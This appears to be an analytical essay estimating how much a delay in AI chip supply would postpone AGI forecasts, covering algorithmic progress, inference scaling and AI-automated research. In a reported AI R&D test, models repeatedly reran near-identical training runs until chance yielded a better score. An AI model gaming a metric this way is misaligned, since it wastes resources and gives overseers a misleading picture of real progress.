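*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% reliability, setting a projected METR horizon of 26.7 hours for September against internal data from OpenAI and Google. The projection is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and nine minutes.

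Part of this difference comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR also times contractors who know little about the project, so an experienced employee would often finish sooner. Some internal tasks may also be impossible as written, and if more than a fifth are, no AI can reach 80% on the whole set.

A factor of 133 is still about seven doublings, which would take roughly four years at the old rate and more than two at the recent one. Forecasting when AI can do a month of messy company work, rather than a month-long METR task, may move the date by more than a two-year hardware delay would.

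## Does algorithmic progress continue when hardware stops growing?

Algorithms would probably keep improving during a hardware delay, but more slowly than forecasters usually assume. When researchers compare old and new pre-training methods at the same small amount of compute, the gain is about 1.5× a year. The usual figure of 3× a year comes from models whose training runs were also growing. Whether the rest of the gain would continue during a delay depends partly on post-training, the later stages of training, which researchers have measured much less, and partly on how well people and AI systems can make up for experiments they can't run.

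### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Ho, in the Epoch AI article on software progress, describes two ways of measuring algorithmic progress. The simpler one is to pick a level of ability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. Few models are at any one level, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

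The other way is to fit an equation that relates performance to model size, training data and release date. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 3× a year came from such an equation. Newer data hasn't changed the central estimate, but it has widened the 95% interval to between 1.5× and 64×. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

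Two analyses from 2025 gave higher figures. Aaron Scher found a median of 16× a year and guessed 20× overall. Ho and colleagues got 6× with their main method and 20× with a simpler regression. The table compares these figures with results from two sets of experiments, described below, in which researchers trained the models themselves.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
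| Epoch AI, 2024 | Equation fitted to published models | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Compute needed for a fixed ability | 16× to 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Equation fitted to benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments extrapolated to frontier scale | 2.1× | Not given |
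| Patel and Han | Experiments at a fixed, small scale | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× (one standard deviation) |

The first four estimates mostly cover pre-training. They also come from years when compute was growing fast, so we can't use them to separate what researchers discovered from what larger training runs made possible. For a hardware delay, that distinction matters more than the exact rate of algorithmic progress.

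Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13× a year, but that rate can't substitute for these measurements because it also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured progress with compute held fixed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building and training a language model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of training text. They trained small models from scratch with different combinations of recipe and text, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

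At the largest budget, better text alone reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes alone reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both at once reduced it by a factor of about 15 (1.57× a year), less than the product of the two separate gains.

Suppose compute normally grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3×, but during a hardware freeze the only progress is a 1.57× yearly improvement in pre-training. A one-year freeze then moves the forecast by ten months, instead of the seven expected if algorithms kept improving 3× a year. A two-year freeze moves it by 20 months.

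The experiment could mislead in either direction. Patel and Han point out that many improvements to the recipes are meant to make larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and these hardly show up in a small model. The experiment also leaves out post-training, which they think produced much of the progress of the last two years. On the other hand, researchers developed these recipes and text collections while their compute was growing, and they might have found fewer of them without new chips.

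The importance of data makes a hardware delay slightly less harmful to developers, who could keep spending on data while they wait for chips. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, although changes to the algorithms themselves were starting to contribute more. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often AI-written text, and Ho notes that they spend billions of dollars on data.

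But producing AI-written text takes inference compute, and checking whether a new filter helps takes experiments. Filtering also has limits. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web archive, and larger models may benefit less from filtering because they have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow a feedback loop in AI research without stopping it.

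### Gains that appear only at larger scale

The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest why progress looks much faster at the frontier than in small models. The researchers started with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and swapped out its components one at a time. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than 2×. Together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, they improved it by 7.9×, less than the 21.7× expected from multiplying the individual gains. Adding published estimates for untested improvements raised the total to about 76× between 2012 and 2023, or 1.5× a year. Epoch AI's estimate for the same period was 22,000×.

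The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformers' advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the two trends to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a 352× gain from switching to early Transformers.

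A further 3.7× came from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. This gain also depends on scale. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is 3,360×, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on what the new models are compared with. Suppose a series of modern Transformers differs only in how much compute each model uses. The models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, simply because they get bigger, but no more efficient relative to a standard Transformer. A developer whose compute is flat would get none of that 63%.

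The 88% figure overstates how much algorithmic progress would stop if hardware stopped growing, because a scale-dependent invention also helps at the scale a developer already has. At 2017 compute levels, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. A developer that adopted it and never bought another chip would have had more than half of the 2023 gain on a log scale; the rest came from growth in compute.

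Write s for the share of algorithmic progress that comes only with growing compute. That share stops during a freeze along with the hardware, so the pass-through becomes

**pass-through = (g_C + s × g_A) / (g_C + g_A)**

With compute growing 5× a year, this gives:

| Share that needs growing compute | Pass-through, algorithms at 3× a year | Shift from a one-year delay | Pass-through, algorithms at 10× a year | Shift from a one-year delay |
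|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 7.1 months | 0.41 | 4.9 months |
| Half | 0.80 | 9.6 months | 0.71 | 8.5 months |
| 88% | 0.95 | 11.4 months | 0.93 | 11.2 months |

The larger this share is, the less it matters whether algorithms improve 3× or 10× a year. This is useful because measurements of that rate vary so widely.

### How strong is the evidence on scale?

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure relies on extrapolating the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope between the two designs is 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multiple is sensitive to that difference. Nobody has spent years learning how to scale LSTMs, and with better tuning they might have kept pace with the other design for longer.

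Epoch AI had also tested for this effect in its 2024 study, by letting newer algorithms change how quickly performance improves with scale, and found it negligible. But that test relied on published models, and Ho now says such data can't reliably identify dependence on scale.

Recent experience also counts against a share as high as 88%. Ho observed in February 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. That year is the closest the industry has come to a freeze in training compute, but it isn't a full test of a hardware delay, because developers were still getting new chips for experiments and for running models.

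Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version of scale dependence. Write T for training compute, A for algorithmic efficiency and C for capabilities:

**C = min(A, T) × T**

Better algorithms raise capabilities here only while A is below T. Once algorithms catch up with the available compute, capabilities stay at T² until more chips arrive, and the pass-through is 1.

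But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected runs to get larger. If compute stayed fixed for a long time, developers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers do now. This is a good argument about a permanent limit, but it is weaker for a delay of one or two years, since a company that expects its new data center next spring has little reason to redirect its research.

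A freeze would also make some discoveries harder. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that an invention whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive or even do harm in a small trial. Conversely, Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that work in small models but fail in large ones. A developer with old chips can still test such ideas at existing scales, but not at the larger scales that new chips would have allowed.

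### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor and compute can replace each other. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by buying much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

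The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labor can replace compute. If σ is above 1, labor can largely replace compute, so research can keep growing on labor alone. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually limits research, however many researchers there are. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. They estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute, and at −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

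We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments used most of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. The assumption is an especially serious problem for the second version, because it forces the number of near-frontier experiments to be constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

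The two versions imply different reductions in research effort from a hardware delay. Suppose compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending and a delay leaves a developer with a third of the research compute it had planned. With σ at 2.58, its research effort falls by a factor of about 1.9. If labor couldn't replace compute at all, research effort would fall by a factor of three.

In the near-frontier version, however, research effort doesn't fall, because it depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. A freeze holds both flat, so the developer can run as many near-frontier experiments as it had planned, since the frontier has stopped moving too. The assumption that most firmly rules out software-only acceleration therefore gives no reason to think that a short freeze would slow research. Evidence that compute limits software-only acceleration is not automatically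 evidence for a high pass-through in a hardware delay.

This holds only while the developer keeps its training runs the same size. If it responds to the delay by moving chips from experiments to training, it runs fewer near-frontier experiments.

Whitfill and Wu's model is also compatible with Davidson's view that compute limits research less than the strictest models imply. Researchers can often predict how a method will perform at full size from a much smaller trial. If a trial with a thousandth of the compute is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. Extrapolating from small trials doesn't remove the compute limit, but getting steadily better at it would loosen the limit without any new chips. AI systems might improve at this faster than people have.

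### Can AI researchers fill the gap?

How much AI systems can speed up algorithmic research without new chips depends on the return to research, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. If AI fully replaces researchers and compute isn't a constraint, progress speeds up on its own whenever r is above 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI, and that the evidence on compute bottlenecks is mixed. The limited data available suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

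Ho thinks such estimates err in both directions. Many assume that algorithms improve 3× a year, and a rate of 10× would raise r. But they also overstate r by crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration. They set r at 1, which means research effort must rise tenfold to keep pace with a tenfold improvement in algorithms. That improvement raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 15 points, so AI can sustain the acceleration only if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive.

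They estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as fast. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, and the engineers were probably overestimating, which would make the true figure lower still. But the figure is an average over a period in which the benefit was rising, so the latest models may be contributing more.

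The margin is also smaller than it appears, because using Ho and Whitfill's range for r instead of 1 lowers the threshold to between 8% and 13% per point, which includes 9%.

Direct tests are less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better post-training method with a fixed supply of compute, much as a developer waiting for chips might. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the models' results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

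Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training slower, and much of the method seems to have come from earlier work. After correcting for this, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which wastes compute that would be scarce during a hardware delay.

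Newer models that had probably been exposed to the published method did better but still couldn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, rebuilt part of the method. So both coming up with a new idea and implementing a known one were still bottlenecks. This evidence comes from a single task, and Owen and Bye expect scores to rise quickly.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar pattern. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to work on them, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

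*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a public competition to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Human researchers cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes by developing Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training. In a later METR experiment on the same problem, AI agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. People were still making progress, at about $2,500 of labor for each 1% of speed-up. Cunningham and Shetty compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the low-hanging fruit and find little when they search further.

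Other evidence suggests that AI already helps a great deal inside the leading companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one AI model post-training another from a fairly vague instruction. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would keep the pace of progress, which recently doubled, from increasing further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which excludes speed-ups from extra compute.

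Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the research behind it, because AI doesn't directly supply more chips or data. Suppose compute keeps growing 5× a year and algorithms had been improving 3× a year. For effective compute to grow twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, algorithms would have to improve about 45× a year. If they kept improving at that rate through a hardware freeze, the pass-through would be 0.3, so a one-year delay would move the forecast by less than four months.

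But Anthropic was still adding compute when it achieved its speed-up, so METR's finding doesn't show what would happen without new chips. AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. During a freeze, any further increase in that share would have to take compute from experiments or training.

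### Chinese developers under export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers' progress is a rough natural experiment. If algorithms improve independently of compute, a developer with fewer chips should fall behind by less than its hardware shortage alone would imply.

Suppose one developer has a tenth of another's compute and both are growing their compute 5× a year. If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, and both have equally good algorithms improving 3× a year, the smaller one is about ten months behind. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, the smaller developer is 17 months behind, the same as its lag in compute. The observed lag between such developers would therefore suggest how much algorithmic progress depends on compute.

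In practice, the lag can be shorter than either figure. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. Ho thinks this is less puzzling if software improves severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek trained its model on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). In an early demonstration, a distilled language model kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Such savings depend on someone else having trained the larger model first, even though they look like algorithmic progress.

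Distillation explains only part of China's catching up, as Ho acknowledges. Chinese developers can also read published research and copy methods that American companies tested on much larger clusters. Some bought advanced chips before the controls took effect. Their compute also kept growing under the controls, so this isn't really a hardware freeze.

A worldwide hardware delay would take away most of these advantages, because the leading developers would have no one ahead of them to copy or distill from. The Chinese case shows that developers can adopt known methods with limited compute, but it is little evidence of how fast the leaders would discover new ones. Even developers that follow others seem to need many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs take only a minority of R&D compute at Chinese companies too.

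### The pass-through that the evidence supports

If pre-training is representative, the fixed-compute experiments imply a fairly high pass-through, the fraction of a hardware delay that carries over to the AGI forecast. If algorithms normally improve 3× a year and slow to 1.5× a year during a hardware freeze, the pass-through is 0.85.

Post-training could lower the pass-through considerably. Suppose algorithms improve 10× a year in total, as Ho guesses, with pre-training contributing 3× and everything else 3.3×. If pre-training slows to 1.5× during the freeze and the rest continues unaffected, algorithms still improve 5× a year, and the pass-through is 0.59.

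Both figures leave out the discoveries that developers would miss for lack of experiments. In the AI Futures Model, these missed discoveries reduce algorithmic progress by about a fifth in the first year of a delay. The same reduction here would raise the two figures to 0.88 and 0.67.

A range of 0.6 to 0.9 months of forecast delay per month of hardware delay therefore seems reasonable, with about 0.75 as a middle value. A one-year hardware delay would push a forecast back by 7 to 11 months, most plausibly about 9. A two-year delay would push it back by 14 to 22 months, probably in the upper half of that range because missing experiments slow progress more in the second year.

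Milestones due soon after a delay begins may move less. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that AI progress would not slow until two or three years after compute growth does.

A pass-through of 1 would require nearly all algorithmic progress to stop when hardware stops growing, which is hard to reconcile with the improvements researchers keep finding at fixed scale. A value below one half would require post-training or AI researchers to keep producing very fast progress on the chips already installed. The recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that possible, and it is the most likely way for the true figure to fall below this range.

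## Can better inference-time methods make up for late hardware?

Better inference-time methods can make up for only part of a hardware delay. In the basic formula, a one-year delay moves the forecast about seven months later. A developer might recover about two of those months by doubling the inference compute it spends on each problem. Recovering all seven would take roughly 4 to 20 times as much inference per problem, which requires chips the developer doesn't have. Methods that get more out of the same chips are more promising, but developers would probably have found most of them without the delay too. In that case, the forecasts with and without the delay both move earlier, and the gap between them stays the same.

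### The methods

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines test-time scaling as spending more computation on a problem without changing the trained model. There are four main ways to do it:

- A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which lets it break the problem into steps and correct its mistakes.
- It can attempt the problem many times, with a checker choosing the best attempt.
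- It can use tools, for example by running code instead of guessing what the code would do.
- Several copies can work as a team, dividing up a job or checking each other's work. Many such teams have relied on elaborate prompts, but Ho and Denain argued in August 2025, in a piece listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that developers would train agents to work together.

Making more attempts at a task doesn't always substitute for making longer ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) an agent needs to solve a given task varies fairly little between successful runs. If a task takes a million tokens, a hundred attempts that each stop at 100,000 will probably all fail.

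A hardware delay limits gains from more computation more than gains from better methods. Suppose a new checker finds the right answer among ten attempts where the old one needed a hundred. The developer then gets the same result with a tenth of the chips, even during a hardware freeze. With the old checker, going from ten attempts to a hundred takes ten times the chips.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some improvements made after training raised performance as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20 would have, at less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

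### The exchange rate between training and inference

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much training compute developers could save by using more inference compute with several techniques. According to their table, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, repeated attempts could save up to one order of magnitude of training compute for about 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference when answers are hard to check. When answers are easy to check, as with a program that has to pass automatic tests, the saving could be as much as three orders of magnitude for six orders of magnitude more inference.

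Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude, or about 3 to 10 times. At that rate, replacing a tenfold increase in training compute would take 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

The newest estimate is from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which compares the best models at different levels of training compute on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25×, but the two token counts differ by only 14×, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in inference compute may be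 smaller still, since models trained with less compute are often smaller and use fewer operations per token.

A missed year of 4.5× growth leaves training compute 0.65 orders of magnitude below plan. Two missed years leave it 1.3 orders below.

| Inference needed to replace 10× training | To replace one missed year | To replace two missed years |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.5× | 20× |
| 14× | 5.7× | 33× |
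| 25× | 8× | 67× |
| 100× | 20× | 410× |

At the 25× rate, doubling the inference compute spent on each problem has the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 1.6. With effective compute growing 13.5× a year, that makes up for a little over two months of hardware delay.

### The cost per task

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, uses a METR chart to estimate what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He puts GPT-5's cost at about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Making up for one missed year with eight times as much inference would raise the AI's cost to a little over $100 an hour, just below the engineer's. Making up for two missed years at the same exchange rate would raise it to almost $900.

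These hourly cost estimates are probably too high. METR estimated GPT-5's costs from an older model's prices, and a budget large enough for the hardest tasks overstates the cost of a typical success. If an agent costs 3% as much as a person, using eight times the inference raises that to about a quarter, which many companies would pay. Using 67 times the inference would make the agent twice as expensive as the person.

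The amount of inference an AI needs also affects whether it counts as reaching a milestone. The AI Futures Model sets a 5% limit on compute for AI coders, so an AI that needs eight times the usual inference to replace a company's engineers may exceed the limit and not qualify as an Automated Coder.

### Where the exchange stops

In Ord's analysis, each agent has a sweet spot where its cost per hour of human work is lowest. At that point, spending 1% more makes the time horizon about 1% longer. At higher spending, the agent reaches what Ord calls its saturation point, where the same 1% gain requires 10% more spending.

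In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a missed year of training growth roughly halves the time horizon. At the sweet spot, a developer could make up for that by spending about twice as much on inference. At the saturation point, it would take about 1,000 times the developer's current inference spending, even if returns fell no further. The increase needed for a given AI model therefore depends on how much inference the developer already uses.

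The more favorable rows of the table may be too optimistic. Villalobos and Atkinson described models that mostly used very little inference, which left plenty of room to add more, and today's reasoning models have already used some of that room. A one-year delay fits within the one order of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson allow for repeated attempts when checking each attempt takes a lot of resources, but a two-year delay exceeds it, so a developer would have to combine several techniques. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the usable range at "often a few orders of magnitude", after which returns diminish.

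Substituting extra inference for extra training also works worst on hard tasks, which matter most to an AGI forecast. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds in a simple mathematical model that extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and the judge choosing between answers is good, but that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Ruiloba Portilla found a similar pattern in two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. The smaller model gained more on some easier tests. If this holds generally, a developer with a smaller model could keep up on routine work but fall behind on long, difficult projects.

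### The jump from reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that o1's likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have needed about 9× as much pre-training compute to match it on GPQA Diamond. Comparisons between two Claude models gave estimates from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

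A tenfold gain from better inference-time methods would bring AGI sooner, but it wouldn't make up for a hardware delay if developers would have found it without the delay too. This holds even for a one-year delay, although a tenfold gain equals about 18 months of training growth at 4.5× a year. Suppose AGI would arrive in 42 months without a delay and 49 with one. If developers find another tenfold gain in either case, the dates become about 32 and 39 months, which are still seven months apart.

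A developer with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't have gotten all of the original gain, either. Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to reasoning training and to longer thinking, so each contributed roughly 3×. Longer thinking made the Claude model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. A developer without enough chips to generate those tokens would have kept only the 3× from reasoning training, which probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

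Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, attributes a smaller share of the improvement to training. In his comparison of the same two Claude models, reasoning training helped somewhat at a fixed number of tokens, but it mainly let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

### Can the gains repeat?

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and at first they could scale up this stage quickly because it used so little compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* noted in May 2025 that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute on this stage for o3 as for o1 four months earlier. It estimated that, at this pace, reasoning training could match the compute of the largest training runs within about a year, and that its growth would then slow to the general rate of about 4× a year.

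Two months later, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had already been trained with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

Ord argues that this nearly exhausted the gains available for little extra compute. He calculates from OpenAI's charts that ten times the reinforcement learning compute improves scores about as much as three times the inference compute, and that 10,000 times as much is needed to match 100 times the inference compute. Once reinforcement learning makes up half of all training compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. That is more than a year of growth in training compute at 4.5× per year, and it improves scores about as much as letting the model think three times as long. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5.

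Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference often helps more than extra reinforcement learning, but calls the evidence for the 10,000× figure thin. The figure rests on slopes estimated from a few points on company charts. Better training methods can also change the slope; in one much smaller-scale study, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute. OpenAI had little reason to save compute on reinforcement learning when that training used such a small share of its total.

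Data from 2026 supports parts of both arguments. Ruiloba Portilla finds that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and that on most tests they can use more tokens before their scores level off. But scores still level off in every period, and there is no consistent trend in how much each extra token adds.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran frontier agents with large inference budgets in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and other fields. It concluded that tests with fixed budgets can understate what agents, especially newer ones, can do. Success rates rose by up to 25% with more computing time, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

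The gains have continued since the first reasoning models, which counts against the idea of a single jump. METR's time horizons have also been doubling faster than before. But developers were adding chips throughout this period. Ord's objection is strongest during a freeze, when methods would keep improving but a developer couldn't multiply its total training by 5.5 at any price.

If better inference-time methods added a steady 2× a year on top of algorithmic progress of 3× a year, for a combined 6×, the share of a hardware delay that passes through to the forecast would fall from 0.58 to 0.46. A one-year delay would then move the forecast by 5.5 months instead of 7, and a two-year delay by 11 months instead of 14.

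One way to repeat the gains is to train models on the results of long thinking. A developer lets a model think for a long time, keeps the best answers, and trains the next model to reach them more quickly. That model can then think for a long time about harder problems. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the conditions for such a loop are in place, because running models keeps getting cheaper, but that we can't tell from public data whether companies are using it successfully.

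### Competing claims on the chips

During a freeze, the chips for extra inference-time reasoning have to come from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. Reinforcement learning and generating training data also need inference. For example, DeepSeek's R1 generated roughly 2 trillion tokens during its reasoning training, according to Epoch AI.

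Whether a developer has enough chips depends on how many problems need more inference. If its hardest research tasks use 2% of its compute, giving each of them eight times as much inference would take 16%, which is difficult but possible. If they already use 20%, the same increase is impossible because it would take 160% of the developer's compute. The share used by these tasks is growing quickly at companies where AI does much of the research.

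Moving chips from training to inference may not help either. Epoch AI shows that when ten times the training compute can replace ten times the inference compute, developers reach a given level of performance with the least compute by splitting it equally between the two. If ten times the training compute can replace 25 times the inference compute, training should get about 58%. Near the best split, moving a few chips in either direction has almost no effect on performance. A developer benefits from moving chips only if its split was wrong to begin with or if it now cares more about a small number of hard problems.

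Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that, even without a delay, demand for tokens is growing about 10× a year and the world's capacity to produce them only 3.4×. A one-year freeze would remove that 3.4× growth in capacity. A company that had planned on that growth, and also needed eight times the inference per task to make up for a weaker model, would need about 28 times its installed capacity.

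Companies short of chips have so far tended to cut inference per task. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers reach their usage limits faster at peak hours and lowered a default setting for its model's thinking. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. In a longer shortage, a company could protect its own research by raising prices or serving fewer customers. It could also rent chips from others, since Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute.

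### Falling prices

Inference is quickly getting cheaper, which eases these conflicts. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer one needed only about 5 million to match that score. The newer model's tokens cost more each, so Epoch AI puts the overall saving at about 3× in eight months.

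Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a broad set of tests fell much faster, by 73× a year, but the result varied enormously with the method. Leaving out the scores affected by the unusually expensive o1 and weighting the rest by precision gave 27×.

A hardware freeze would stop the part of the decline that comes from better chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate from *The Price of Progress* that better algorithms account for about 3× a year, after allowing for hardware and competition. If that continued, after a year a company could provide the same service to its customers with a third of the chips. For a company that uses half its compute to serve customers, this would free a third of its total compute. But with demand growing 10× a year, the company would soon need all of the freed compute to serve customers.

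Much of the 3× also comes from smaller models learning to do what larger ones did before. Forecasts already count that as algorithmic progress.

### Counting the gains once

Cotra's model leaves out inference-time methods, so adjusting its forecast for them is reasonable. Davidson's model already has an input for using longer thinking in place of a bigger training run, so anyone who wants to allow for better methods should change that input instead of subtracting months from the forecast afterward.

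In the basic formula, Epoch AI's pre-training rate of 3× a year leaves out most of these gains, while Ho's rate of 10× a year already includes the gains from reasoning training.

The AI Futures Model and Whitfill and colleagues' model include gains from inference-time methods through benchmark trends. METR measures time horizons by running agents until their performance stops improving, so the trend already reflects better reasoning and larger token budgets. Ord estimates that the number of tokens an agent generates per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years, or roughly 5× a year. Some of that growth reflects longer tasks. But if larger token budgets explain part of the time-horizon trend, late chips would slow that part too, even though neither model has a separate input for it.

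Counting algorithmic gains twice can lead to the absurd conclusion that late chips bring AGI forward. With compute growth of 4.5× a year and Ho's 10× a year for algorithms, a one-year hardware delay pushes the forecast back by 4.7 months. Subtracting another tenfold gain because reasoning methods might improve during the delay pulls the forecast forward by 7.3 months, so AGI appears to arrive two and a half months earlier than it would with no delay.

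## How should a delay be added to a published forecast?

The adjustment should include only the part of the delay that the forecast doesn't already assume. Most published forecasts expect compute growth to slow, partly because of the same construction times and power shortages reported in the news. Multiplying the remaining delay by the pass-through gives the shift, which applies to the whole probability distribution, not just the median. If hardware slips by a year on average, the forecast moves about 6 to 11 months later.

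### What the forecasts already assume

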